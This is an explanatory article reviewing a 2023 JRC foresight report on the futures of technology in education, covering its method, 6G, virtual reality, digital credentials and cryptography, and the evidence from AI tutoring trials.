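# Ilkka Tuomi's JRC work on the futures of technology in education

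## The report, its authors and its method

*On the Futures of Technology in Education* (2023) is a report by Ilkka Tuomi, Romina Cachia and Daniel Villar-Onrubia about digital technologies that may change how people learn, teach and prove what they know. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science and knowledge service, published it for policymakers in the European Union. It covers future wireless networks, virtual reality, digital certificates, data about learners and artificial intelligence (AI), and the authors discuss them all in light of theories of learning. The report is a work of foresight, which is organised thinking about possible futures. Foresight is meant to inform present decisions and does not have to predict what will happen.

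The JRC's catalogue lists 20 September 2023 as the publication date of the report by Tuomi and colleagues. Some citations give 2022, but that cannot be right because the authors discuss products launched in March and April 2023.

Tuomi trained as a theoretical physicist and has a doctorate in philosophy from the University of Helsinki, according to *Ilkka Tuomi*, a short profile by the Spanish foundation Fundación la Caixa. According to *Tuomi, Ilkka*, a Finnish profile by Inforte, he worked at the Nokia Research Center from 1987 to 2001, spent the last two of those years as a visiting scholar at Berkeley studying innovation networks with the sociologist Manuel Castells, and joined the JRC's institute in Seville as a visiting scientist in 2002. Since 2005 he has led Meaning Processing, an independent research outfit. Tuomi, the lead author, therefore knew the Commission well but was outside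 it in 2023, while Cachia and Villar-Onrubia wrote as JRC staff in Seville.

The JRC supplies evidence for policy but does not make policy, and the report carries the usual notice that its contents do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. National, regional and local governments run Europe's schools, and under Article 6 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union the Union may only support what they do. The Union has much stronger powers over personal data, digital markets and the sale of AI products, which probably helps to explain why a report on education contains so much about data law and the structure of the AI industry.

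Tuomi covered some of the same ground in an earlier JRC report, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Learning, Teaching, and Education* (2018). The JRC's catalogue lists Marcelino Cabrera Giraldez, Riina Vuorikari and Yves Punie for that title, but the 2023 reference list credits Tuomi as the author. The 2018 report described the state of AI and offered policymakers concepts for thinking about its effects on education. The 2023 report repeats two of its arguments. The first is that AI systems that learn from data do so in the manner of behaviourist conditioning, so what they acquire can fairly be called "artificial instincts". The second is that such systems may fail to recognise creative or new learning because they detect patterns in the past.

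Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code, usually from a written instruction, arrived between the two reports. Researchers on AI in education had mostly worked with systems in which human experts wrote out the subject knowledge and the rules. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and students began using a general-purpose system not designed for schools. Tuomi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, seemed able to match some human performance across a wide range of intellectual tasks. They kept the comparison with instincts but added that these models' unexpected ability to generalise and handle abstractions now needed serious study, both for theories of learning and the design of educational software.

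### How the authors worked

Tuomi wrote the first draft. The analysis drew on academic research, the three authors' earlier work and "grey" literature (reports and other documents from outside academic publishing). The reference list includes works by John Dewey and Lev Vygotsky, as well as a Goldman Sachs estimate of jobs exposed to automation, a venture capital firm's predictions about learning and a news story about a start-up's fundraising pitch.

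The authors then held two workshops and invited researchers from three continents to validate the draft's ideas, structure and content. Other education experts sent comments without attending. The authors revised the text in response, and Commission officials gave feedback on the final draft. The acknowledgements list fifteen experts and twelve officials.

"Validate" is a strong word for this procedure. The method section doesn't give the number of participants, list the questions or record any point on which the experts disagreed or changed the authors' minds. The report also cites work by many of the fifteen experts, including Paulo Blikstein, Simon Buckingham Shum, Keri Facer, Jeremy Roschelle, Neil Selwyn and Mike Sharples. Such reviewers are well placed to catch a misuse of their own research, but less likely to object that the authors chose the wrong research.

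The authors complain that visions of educational technology mostly leave out the views of less privileged people, and quote Selwyn's warning that this lack of diversity "leads to narrow and unimaginative discussions about what AI ought to be". Yet they picked workshop participants for the quality of their research. Teachers, students and parents do not appear in their account of the workshops.

The report does not contain a formal set of scenarios, although Carlos Torrecilla Salinas, head of the JRC's digital economy unit, writes in the foreword that it aims to "identify potential scenarios" for the use of new technologies, AI above all. A scenario study usually sets out several different futures side by side, so that readers can ask how a given policy would fare in each. Wieczorek's *Using ethical scenarios to explore the future of artificial intelligence* does this for primary and secondary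 schools. It builds four scenarios to support ethical debate, because many AI tools for schools are still in development and there is little experience of their use to draw on. Tuomi and colleagues knew this tradition and listed examples of it, but they called their own approach "more idiosyncratic" and suggested that others could add formal foresight methods later.

They also considered a more technical method, in which an analyst breaks a popular vision into parts and asks whether expected advances would make each part work. For example, personalised teaching by an intelligent tutoring system (software that picks a student's next task from an estimate of what the student knows) needs a model of the subject, a model of the student's knowledge, a model of how to teach, learning materials and an interface. The authors preferred to combine technological forecasts with educational theory, and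 had found few earlier studies that did this.

The authors begin with what engineers expect and then interpret it using a theory of learning. Engineers expect sixth-generation (6G) mobile networks, for instance, to sense people and objects as well as carry messages. Dewey held that learning begins when a habitual action fails to bring the expected result, and so is rooted in practical dealings with material things. Together, these ideas suggest that a network linking objects, places and people in real time could change how people learn, beyond giving them faster access to information. The authors propose this effect as something to investigate and do not try to measure it.

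### Reasoning about a future without facts

Tuomi and colleagues base their method on the view that nobody can have empirical facts about the future, because it does not exist yet, so such facts cannot justify a policy. Policymakers have to rely instead on knowledge of the past and present, argument, experiment and a choice of values. The authors therefore argue that policymakers should state their values openly, and suggest starting from Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges well-being by what people are able to do and be.

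The authors describe their reasoning as abductive, a term that goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction derives what must follow from given premises, and induction generalises from cases. Abduction proposes a hypothesis that would explain something puzzling and leaves further inquiry to test it. The authors want abduction to guide their use of evidence, since researchers who have a hypothesis can see which observations would count for or against it.

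This is a reasonable use of the idea, with one weakness. A doctor who reasons abductively starts from symptoms the patient has, whereas Tuomi and colleagues start from developments that engineers anticipate, so any error in the engineers' expectations carries over into the hypothesis.

The authors mainly criticise other people's visions of technology for changing one thing and assuming the rest of the world stays the same. Predictive models need that assumption, but it is false in practice. The authors give the example of marking homework. Teachers spend many hours on it and governments want to make teaching more attractive, so marking software looks like an obvious remedy. But AI's promoters also expect it to give students continuous feedback while they work, which would leave little homework to mark. A ministry that bought the marking software would have paid to speed up a task that was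 disappearing. It would also have made the task harder to abandon, because automation entrenches existing practice. The authors would rather ask first what constraints schools will face in future, and only then what technology could do about them.

Tuomi had set out a theory of foresight some years earlier. Tuomi (2019), in *Chronotopes of foresight*, separates three approaches by the picture of time on which they rely. ("Chronotope", literally "time-space", is a term from the Russian neurophysiologist A. A. Ukhtomsky that the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin later applied to the development of literary forms.)

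- Probabilistic foresight treats the future as a repetition of the past. A ministry that projects school rolls from birth records and earlier enrolment works this way.
- Possibilistic foresight tells stories about several futures that could emerge. Tuomi's example is the scenario method of Peter Schwartz and the consultancy Global Business Network. He objects that the stories may differ while the forces and trends behind them still extend the past, which leaves the method poorly equipped for anything new in kind.
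- Constructivist foresight gives up the aim of knowing the future and tries to create it. It works through dialogue, and makes room for radical innovation from the start.

Tuomi does not tell planners to discard the first two. Knowing when to use which is, for him, part of making strategy.

The 2023 report looks like a hybrid under this classification. Its subtitle refers to "emerging trends", and Tuomi had said that trends tie scenario methods to the past. Its stated purpose, to open up discussion of alternative futures, is closer to constructivist foresight, but its workshops tested an existing draft, which is quite different from creating a future in dialogue. *Six foresight frames* (Minkkinen, Auffermann and Ahokas, 2019) offers a more detailed classification. It sorts policy foresight by how unpredictable its practitioners take the future to be and how much change they pursue, which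 gives six frames: predictive, planning, scenaric, visionary, critical and transformative. The report's chapter on networks seems nearest to the predictive frame, and its passages on commercial visions of education seem nearest to the critical one.

The report argues that a public body has reason to imagine the future even though nobody can know it, because people act on the futures they imagine and whoever supplies those images influences what happens. For questions of method, it refers readers to *Making the futures of AI in education: Why and how imagining the future matters* (2022), a five-page article by the futures researcher Riel Miller and Tuomi. A study by Blikstein, Yipu Zheng and Karen Zhuqian Zhou gives the argument some empirical support. They analysed how people talk about AI in education and found that technology firms were putting considerable effort into redefining intelligence,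 education and learning. Those definitions then reach teachers and officials as pictures of the future. If they are right, a government that declines to imagine futures for its schools will end up working with the vendors' versions. Both articles appeared in *Futures of artificial intelligence in education*, the December 2022 issue of the *European Journal of Education*.

### Forecasts, priorities and Selwyn's objection

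Tuomi and colleagues deny that anyone can foresee technology, and they cite the historian David Nye's finding that past predictions about the telephone and the personal computer were little better than chance. Yet they make many forecasts themselves. They write that 6G "will redefine our relationship with material reality" and that the internet built on it "will profoundly change" how people know, learn and act, but they attach no probability to either claim. They are more careful about the AI industry, saying outright that nobody knows what it will look like. They sketch one future in which a few giant firms dominate and another in which smaller ones catch up. These sketches are the closest they come to writing scenarios.

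The authors state an estimate about jobs more firmly in the conclusions than in the introduction. In the introduction, they report that Goldman Sachs economists estimated roughly two-thirds of current jobs to be exposed "to some degree" to automation by AI. In the conclusions, they write that as many as two-thirds of existing jobs "will be exposed" in the coming years, without the qualification or the attribution to the economists. A policymaker who read only the conclusions would take away a firmer claim than the evidence supports.

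The report also has no explicit rule for choosing technologies. The authors say that they looked for high potential to change society and for relevance to education, and that they did not aim for a complete list. These criteria are sensible, but almost any technology could meet them. Without a threshold or a scoring scheme, another team could follow the same steps and choose different technologies.

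In *The future of AI and education*, Selwyn (2022), of Monash University in Australia, asks researchers and officials to concentrate on "actually existing" AI and to stop overselling speculative machines. Selwyn also warns that AI is poor at modelling social contexts and at simulating human intelligence and emotion, that its use does social harm, that claims about it carry values, and that its environmental impact needs closer attention. Selwyn considers the use of AI in education a political act that already affects different groups differently.

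Selwyn's article directly follows one by Tuomi in the same journal issue. In the 2023 acknowledgements, the authors thank Selwyn as one of the fifteen experts, but they do not say whether he reviewed the draft, attended a workshop or helped in some other way, and their thanks do not imply that he agreed with them. They had clearly listened to his criticisms, since they discuss the energy that AI consumes, the commercial interests behind it and the values in every choice of technology. His objection about "actually existing" AI applies strongly to the pages on 6G, a network that did not exist, but much less to the pages on generative AI, where the authors describe products that students and teachers could already use.

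The authors answer this kind of objection by saying that they want to help locate and prioritise trends for further study, so that others can gather evidence for policy. The homework example gives this answer some support, because if automation locks practices in, a government that waits until a technology is in every classroom will act too late. But setting priorities requires some ranking, and the report's ranking is hard to make out. In the summary, the authors name wireless connectivity as the innovation most likely to affect the information and media environment in the coming years. Two chapters later, they write that the most important technology for education in the next years is perhaps data. These claims could both be true, since the media environment is wider than education, but an official with money for one research programme would still not know which to fund.

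The answer also depends on researchers being able to recognise good evidence, which Tuomi has since treated as an open problem. In *What counts as evidence in AI & ED* (2025), he grants that existing studies suggest some positive effects of AI in education, but argues for a new conception of evidence for policy.

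## Faster networks, virtual reality and digital credentials

Tuomi and colleagues rank wireless connectivity, meaning both 5G and 6G, above every other innovation for its effect on the information environment. They think 5G, which operators already run, will make virtual reality more practical because it carries more data with less delay than 4G. 6G would also sense the positions and movements of people and objects. Tuomi and colleagues call the outcome the next internet, in which 6G networks, immersive devices and linked data join the physical and digital worlds in real time.

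### 6G and digital twins

Tuomi and his co-authors think the most important use of 6G for learning will be the digital twin, a live digital copy of a physical thing. Sensors keep the copy up to date, and commands given to the copy can change the original. The delay must be short in both directions, because a copy that lags behind its original misleads anyone who acts on it. They therefore expect much of the computing to move from distant data centres to machines close to the user.

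Suppose a class looks after a greenhouse through a digital twin. A student opens a vent on the screen and a motor opens the real one. The student expects the greenhouse to cool, but it gets warmer because the air outside is hotter. On Dewey's account, learning starts here, because a habitual action has failed and the student has to work out why. Vygotsky argued that children internalise practical actions, and that the tools of their time, such as this screen, shape those actions and can become instruments of thought. Piaget held that knowledge is a relation between the knower and the thing known, and that learning changes both. A twin that students can act on fits his view better than a diagram they can only look at.

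These theories give good reasons to let students act on real things, but they do not show that students need 6G to do it. Wi-Fi and a cheap sensor would be enough for the greenhouse, where a temperature reading can arrive a second late without harm. A very good digital twin might even hinder learning, because if the software forecasts the result before the student opens the vent, it removes the surprise that Dewey thought necessary. The paper acknowledges that people understand the consequences of the next internet only superficially, and it calls for research on educational uses.

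They expected 6G to support immersive experiences by the end of the decade, and that timetable has held up fairly well. In June 2026 3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks, agreed dates for the first 6G specifications. FirstNet, the US authority for public-safety communications, lists a protocol freeze in December 2028 and a final freeze in March 2029. The equipment maker Ericsson's *6G standardization timeline, key milestones, and RAN decisions* gives 2030 for the first commercial systems. China's telecoms research academy expects much the same, according to a Chinese press report by 张 (2026), *6G研发进入关键窗口期*. Most classrooms would presumably get 6G some years later.

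The design of 6G looks less radical than Tuomi and his co-authors expected. They wrote that 6G would "move beyond the cellular network paradigm", perhaps with access points built into classrooms and data sent through LED lights. But 3GPP has made 5G technologies the foundation of the 6G radio link, as Montojo (2026) of the chip company Qualcomm explains in *Building the 6G standard*. According to Ericsson, 6G will reuse most of 5G's error-correcting codes and keep a very similar signal structure, partly so the two can share spectrum. It will also allow channels up to 400 MHz wide, compared with 100 MHz in 5G's mid-band spectrum, which makes higher speeds possible.

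The educational argument depends on sensing, which is still part of the plan. IEEE ComSoc's *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21* lists it among the topics of a June 2026 summit on the standard, and 张 describes it as part of the emerging architecture. But 3GPP has not yet decided how base stations will exchange sensing data with the rest of the network.

### Virtual reality

Virtual reality surrounds the user with an artificial environment, usually through a headset. Augmented reality adds digital content to the user's view of the real world. Tuomi and colleagues adopt the Stanford researcher Jeremy Bailenson's rule that such tools are worth using for experiences that would be dangerous, impossible, counterproductive or expensive in real life. A trainee can make mistakes on a hazardous machine, and a history class can walk through a city that no longer exists. A geography student can cut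 down a virtual forest to see what happens to the soil, which would be counterproductive with a real one. Teachers normally leave such experiences out, so Tuomi and colleagues conclude that virtual reality could widen what people learn without replacing existing lessons.

The rule is risky because some experiences are dangerous for what they do to the mind, and a convincing simulation may do the same. The authors warn that simulating dangerous, impossible or counterproductive experiences can cause psychological harm, particularly to children and adolescents. They imagine a student who burns Rome as Nero, and a game that immerses students in bullying to teach its effects. They think both could be educational but raise ethical questions. They do not suggest how a teacher should tell a useful shock from a harmful one.

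There was also little evidence of benefit in 2023. The authors found many small studies but thought the technology was changing too fast for general conclusions about learning. Their best examples came from medicine. In 2020, surgeons at Johns Hopkins operated on two patients' spines while wearing headsets that overlaid scans of the patients' anatomy on what the surgeons saw.

The authors warned that demanding hardware might delay wide adoption for several years. They noted that Meta had spent about $50 billion on the field by the end of 2022, against $6 billion in revenue since 2019. They expected headsets to become smaller, lighter and cheaper quickly. However, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global XR (AR & VR Headsets) Market Share* (2026), Meta, the market leader, raised its prices in 2026 as memory chips became more expensive, and virtual reality shipments in the second quarter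 were 18% lower than a year earlier. Demand from businesses and governments held up better, partly because they use headsets to work with digital twins.

Other market researchers define the categories differently and get different totals. IDC's *Augmented and Virtual Reality Headsets Market Insights* (2026) reports that the whole market grew 5.1% in the second quarter, while virtual reality fell 37.6% and mixed reality fell 22.3%. The research firm Omdia counted 1.9 million headsets and display glasses in the first half of the year, down 38.7%, according to Telecompaper's *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in H1 on headset slump*. Glasses rose from 10.2% to 25.8% of the total, which implies that headset shipments roughly halved.

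All three sets of figures show headsets declining, while glasses are growing fast. Ubrani (2026) reports a 167% rise in smart glasses in the first quarter in IDC's *Smart Glasses Surge*. Meta, Apple, Samsung and Huawei have all delayed or scaled back headsets in favour of lightweight glasses, according to an Omdia analyst quoted in Advanced Television's *VR market under pressure as AI smart glasses take-off* (2026). The report had mentioned that such glasses can show translated subtitles during a conversation. They seem much less suited than headsets to Bailenson's cases, such as simulating a burning building, because the wearer can still see the classroom. None of these figures measures use in schools, but schools mostly buy what manufacturers make for larger markets.

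### Micro-credentials and lists of skills

A micro-credential is a certificate for a short course or a single skill. Tuomi and colleagues describe three uses. Some micro-credentials are permits, such as the "hygiene passport" that a restaurant worker may need before handling food. Some are signals to employers, such as a certificate that someone can write queries in the database language SQL. Others express an identity, such as a badge that participants in an online course may receive and display as a sign of effort or membership.

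A credential can serve as a permit, a signal to employers or a badge, and the authors suggest that these three uses may need different infrastructures. Policy documents on "micro-credentials" in general can easily miss this. A permit is valuable because a rule keeps people without it out of the job. A signal is worth only what employers think it is worth, and the authors found limited evidence on that. A badge can matter to its owner even if no employer ever looks at it.

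Signals also need somebody to define the skill. Software now extracts skill terms from online job advertisements, and ESCO, the European Union's classification of skills and occupations, contains more than 13,000 skill definitions. The authors have several objections to relying on such lists:

- Job advertisements may not describe what employers need, and data drawn from them lean towards professional occupations.
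- A term can stay in a company's personnel system for decades while the work behind it changes, so the list looks more stable than the skill.
- Many listed skills mirror a particular technology. Every device creates skills of making and maintaining it, and these go out of date along with the device.
- The lists suit what the educator Paulo Freire called the "banking model", in which a teacher or a machine deposits knowledge in the student. They have little room for knowledge that people create as they work.

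Tuomi and his co-authors concede that a fixed list of skills can be useful as long as workplace routines stay the same. They also use such lists as evidence, citing a study that sorted more than 13,000 skills required by employers and associated advanced digital skills with 10.8% higher pay. Their criticism is strongest when a list is treated as an account of learning or as the aim of education. They think education should aim instead for agency, a person's ability to act, with understanding, on goals they have reason to value. The criticism is weaker when a list is used as an index that helps an employer in one country read a certificate from another.

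The argument that skills will soon go out of date, and that the traditional concept of skill will become inadequate, relies on the Goldman Sachs estimate that two-thirds of jobs are exposed to AI. The conclusions state this estimate more strongly than the introduction, which described the jobs as exposed "to some degree". That may mean AI could do a few of a job's tasks, which would leave most of its skills in use. The conclusions also omit the same economists' estimate that generative AI could replace up to a quarter of current work, which is a better measure of how much work is at stake.

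### Proving that someone holds a diploma

A paper diploma is easy to forge and slow to check. A university signs a verifiable credential with a digital signature that only its private key can produce, and an employer checks the signature with the university's public key. The report also discusses decentralised identifiers, addresses that can point to a person, an object or an idea as well as a web page. Each identifier comes with a document containing the keys needed to check claims about whatever it identifies. According to the report, these identifiers are more disruptive than the credentials because they could bring physical things into the same network as people and documents.

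An ordinary digital diploma may reveal grades and a date of birth to an employer who only needs to know that the diploma exists. A zero-knowledge proof, which Tuomi and colleagues describe briefly, avoids this by showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

A university gives everyone who earns a certain diploma the same secret number, 7. It then calculates 2⁷ = 128, divides by 23 and publishes the remainder, 13. Anyone could work back from 13 to 7, but with numbers hundreds of digits long there is no publicly known way for an ordinary computer to do so in a reasonable time. An applicant can now show an employer that they know the secret:

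1. The applicant picks a random number, say 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16.
2. The employer sends back a random challenge between 0 and 10, say 5.
3. The applicant multiplies the challenge by the secret and adds the random number, which gives 5 × 7 + 4 = 39. In this arithmetic the powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps, so the applicant subtracts 33 and sends 6.
4. The employer checks that 2⁶ and 16 × 13⁵ leave the same remainder after division by 23. Both leave 18.

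Someone who does not know the secret can prepare for only one of the eleven possible challenges, and real systems have far too many possible challenges for guessing to work. The employer learns nothing about the secret because the applicant's random number hides it. The employer could even produce a perfect-looking record of the exchange without the applicant's help, by choosing the challenge and the answer first and then calculating the opening number to match, so the record cannot reveal the secret.

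The toy system is flawed because a graduate could tell a friend the number. Practical systems instead tie a signed credential to a key on the holder's device and prove a statement about that credential, for example that its degree field is "nursing".

Tuomi and his co-authors connect zero-knowledge proofs to the EU digital wallet, an app in which people will be able to store official documents, including diplomas. They write that the wallet's version of these proofs is called "attestable attributes", which confuses attestations with zero-knowledge proofs. An attestation is a signed statement about a person, and a zero-knowledge proof is one way to use such a statement without handing it over. The EU adopted its wallet law in 2024 and gave member states until the end of 2026 to offer one. This supports their expectation that the wallet would arrive, but employers won't necessarily ask for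 it just because member states have to offer it.

### Blockchain and code-breaking

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep, designed so that nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. Its supporters hoped it would let people own a lifelong record of their learning. Tuomi and colleagues noted that attempts to build "blockchain universities" had failed, and they doubted that blockchain met education's most pressing needs.

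Blockchain certificates also raise a legal problem. European data-protection law gives people a right to have personal data corrected or erased in some circumstances, and a blockchain prevents both by design. Under the law, someone is also supposed to be responsible for the data, but supporters of blockchains advertise that nobody controls them. The JRC work leaves open whether a certificate on a blockchain counts as personal data at all.

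Their objection about energy is weaker. They say Bitcoin uses 707 kilowatt-hours per transaction and describe a more efficient design for Ethereum, another large blockchain, as "upcoming". Ethereum had already switched to that design in September 2022, a year before the report came out, and cut its electricity use by more than 99%. A blockchain run by a few known institutions also does not need Bitcoin's energy-intensive method.

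Code-breaking is a more serious problem. Blockchains and digital signatures depend on calculations like the one from 13 back to 7 being too hard with full-size numbers. Someone with a large enough quantum computer could do them, work out a university's private key and forge its diplomas. The authors expected today's public-key cryptography to become obsolete within 10 to 15 years, and wrote that it was not clear how the problem would be solved. That was too pessimistic even in 2023, because the US standards agency NIST had chosen its first replacement algorithms in July 2022. It published three finished standards in August 2024.

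The JRC report did not consider that AI might find weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography itself. In July 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on two algorithms (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). One was a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher, and the other was HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Neither attack affected systems in use, and HAWK was only a candidate in NIST's process, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), thought the timing could hardly be better because the world was still choosing its new algorithms, unless AI undermines all the hard problems that cryptography uses.

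On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies are withholding their methods and did not name the algorithms. Both have brought forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the findings prompted a US National Security Agency warning earlier that week.

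The public therefore cannot tell whether the discovery affects the signatures on digital diplomas. Still, the discovery weakens the report's assumption that the danger would arrive with commercial quantum computers at the start of the 2030s, because a mathematical shortcut can appear without warning and may not need a new kind of machine. This adds to the case against putting certificates on a blockchain, where old entries stay as they are. A university that keeps its own records can instead sign every diploma again with a new algorithm and cancel the old signatures.

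## AI in tutoring, writing and assessment

Researchers were building computer tutors decades before ChatGPT. An intelligent tutoring system forms an estimate of the student, called a learner model, which the student cannot see in traditional systems. Tuomi and colleagues think there is a strong case for showing it to the student, and much of their writing on AI and learning builds on that argument.

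### The estimate behind a computer tutor

Bayesian knowledge tracing is a popular way to estimate what a student has learned. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* that the method treats a topic as either learned or not learned, and relies only on whether each answer was right or wrong.

Suppose the system starts with a 50% estimate that a pupil knows how to add fractions. Its designers assume that pupils who know the method still get 10% of answers wrong through carelessness, and that pupils who don't will guess 20% right. Asked for 1/2 + 1/3, the pupil works out 5/6 but types 5/5. Among 100 pupils like her, 5 of the 50 who know the method would get the answer wrong, as would 40 of the 50 who don't. Only 5 of those 45 wrong answers come from pupils who know the method, so the estimate falls to 11%. The system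 also assumes a 10% chance that a pupil who didn't know the method learned it from the attempt, which raises the estimate to 20%.

If the model is hidden, the pupil gets easy exercises on common denominators without knowing why. An open learner model shows her the 20% and the answer that caused it. She can say she mistyped and ask for another question. If the system drops the mistyped answer and she gets the next one right, the same arithmetic gives 84%. She has also had to think about what she knows, and supporting such reflection was the original purpose of open learner models.

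The pupil could be wrong about herself. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, students who used AI in a large Turkish trial, even high achievers, were too optimistic about their own learning. A sensible system would therefore respond to a pupil's correction by asking another question rather than simply overwriting the estimate.

A chatbot built on a large language model normally has no explicit learner model. Tuomi and colleagues note that older learner models took experts great effort to build by hand, whereas a language model forms a temporary picture of the student from the conversation. They expected developers to add external memory so that chatbots could keep lasting learner models with little effort. The temporary picture is convenient, but it doesn't include an explicit figure, such as 20%, that the pupil could dispute.

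Besides tutoring, AI software marks work for teachers and helps institutions predict who will drop out. In *State of the art and practice in AI in education*, Holmes and Tuomi (2022) develop a typology of these systems and argue that different uses rest on different ideas of what AI and education are or could be. The fractions tutor, for instance, rests on the idea that education means getting pupils through a list of topics.

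### Mastery and shared agency

The JRC report cites Tuomi's *Beyond Mastery* (2024) for the claim that mastering content is important but only auxiliary to learning. On this view, the main purpose of learning is to develop thinking. A pupil who works on fractions, for example, should also get better at noticing when she is confused and deciding what to try next. Tuomi and colleagues find this emphasis on reflection and self-control in Dewey, Vygotsky and Piaget.

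Another reason they give for the shift is that subject knowledge has become easy to look up and often goes out of date quickly. This seems a weak argument about schools. Fractions have not gone out of date, and a pupil who can't add them can't tell when a chatbot has added them wrongly.

The report's central idea about AI is that learner, teacher and machine share agency. In many older tutoring systems, the student did what the machine chose. Students regain some control when they can edit the system's model of them as learners. The authors point out that teachers and students have always shared control, because teachers guide what students do. Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development" is the thinking a child can manage only with help from someone who can already do it. The child gradually takes over from the helper. An AI tutor can now give some of this help, so somebody has to decide how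 much it gives and when it should stop.

Discussions of AI safety often call for a "human in the loop", a person who can understand and overrule the system. Tuomi and colleagues argue that people have to learn to do this. Engineers tend to treat transparency as access to information, but Sen observed that people's ability to turn a resource into action depends on their own characteristics, their relationships and the norms around them. A nine-year-old who sees "20%" on a screen can use that information only if she understands that the number is a guess and if pupils in her classroom are allowed to question it.

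This is probably the most useful idea in the report, and later research has taken up a similar one. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI study materials in a university course, uses the term "judgement burden" for the work of checking what AI produces. It predicts that when students do this checking themselves, AI will help the stronger ones most, and that when a tutor checks the materials first, weaker students will benefit. The paper also cites an experiment in which an AI business mentor helped high-performing Kenyan entrepreneurs but made low performers do worse, so the average effect was zero.

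### What the tutoring trials found

The best-known warning comes from a trial in Turkey, described by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial ran in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 high-school students in about fifty classrooms, over four 90-minute sessions. While practising mathematics, one group used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, another used a version instructed to protect learning by giving hints and withholding answers, and a third worked without AI.

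During practice, grades were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor version. When the researchers then tested everyone without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The tutor version's guardrails largely prevented this harm, but its users did no better than the group without AI, as KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports.

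GPT-4 is now an old model, but a more capable one would not necessarily have helped. Bastani and colleagues found that students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch", and a chatbot that gets more answers right is easier to rely on in this way. In Vygotsky's terms, the chatbot kept doing the part of the task that the student was supposed to take over.

Some of the same researchers later got a better result in Taipei. Chung and colleagues ran a five-month Python course in ten high schools in 2025 and analysed data from 770 students. All the students had the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers until a student had made a real effort. Half worked through a fixed sequence of problems, and an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half. The new algorithm estimated each student's starting level, learning speed and ceiling, using evidence that included the number of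 serious attempts and the quality of the student's questions to the chatbot. Tracking only right and wrong answers would have failed because beginners' code rarely runs the first time, so the system would have estimated that no one was learning.

Students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI. The paper says this equals six to nine months of schooling "by some estimates", which is hard to take literally for reordering exercises during a five-month course. Still, 0.15 is a respectable gain for software that added no teaching time. Both groups had the chatbot, so the comparison does not show what it contributed.

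AI also did better in two British trials. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi, followed 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five schools. Students who got a question wrong received a prewritten hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with an AI model whose messages a human tutor approved or changed. On the first question of the next topic, 66.2% of students succeeded after supervised AI, 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after a hint. The 5.5-point lead over human tutors is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The lead over hints is much more certain. Google and Eedi were testing their own products, and the trial gives little evidence of what the AI would do alone, since a tutor read every message before a student did.

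Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, independently tested Medly, an AI tutor for science, in English secondary schools. Pupils revised a topic for about 30 minutes a week for four weeks, either with Medly or with whatever else they liked. Medly users averaged 13.95 marks out of 35 on the final test and the others 11.39, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. Only 644 of the 929 pupils who started took the final test, and the dropout rate was higher in the comparison group (33.2%) than in the Medly group (27.7%). Harrison and colleagues call the result preliminary and warn that developers may change a product so much during a trial that the findings apply to a version schools can no longer buy.

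The trials suggest that AI tutoring can help when it is designed to make students work. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reaches a similar conclusion about AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students, in which the AI prompted reflection and was not allowed to give answers. That study looked at how students regulate their own learning, whereas the tutoring trials tested mathematics, Python and science, the kind of subject mastery that Tuomi considers auxiliary. The tutoring trials lend support to AI for teaching content, but leave the report's larger hopes for developing students' thinking mostly untested.

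### Writing with AI

Automated writing tools pose the most obvious threat to those larger hopes. The report quotes a commentator at Stanford who called them a disaster in the making because "becoming a good writer is the same thing as becoming a good thinker". Tuomi and colleagues respond by citing Vygotsky, who thought writing was an unnatural skill for a child. A small child who speaks gets a reaction at once and has no obvious reason to write the words down. Yet through instruction the child takes in systems of concepts that make more abstract thinking possible. Tuomi and colleagues conclude that asking whether AI corrodes creativity is about as informative as asking whether a pencil does, and they would rather ask how AI can become part of a person's thinking.

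The JRC work cites the "writing synth hypothesis" of Simon Buckingham Shum, a researcher in learning analytics. He suggests that generative AI could open up writing much as digital workstations and synthesizers opened up music, and that people would learn to write differently. Since the early 1990s, those tools have let people without access to an expensive studio make professional-quality music by combining and editing sounds.

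The comparison works well for people who want a finished text, but less well for school essays, which teachers set mainly for what students learn while writing them. A musician using a synthesizer also still has to choose and arrange the sounds, and a writer using a pencil still has to compose the text, whereas a chatbot can produce a whole essay from one sentence.

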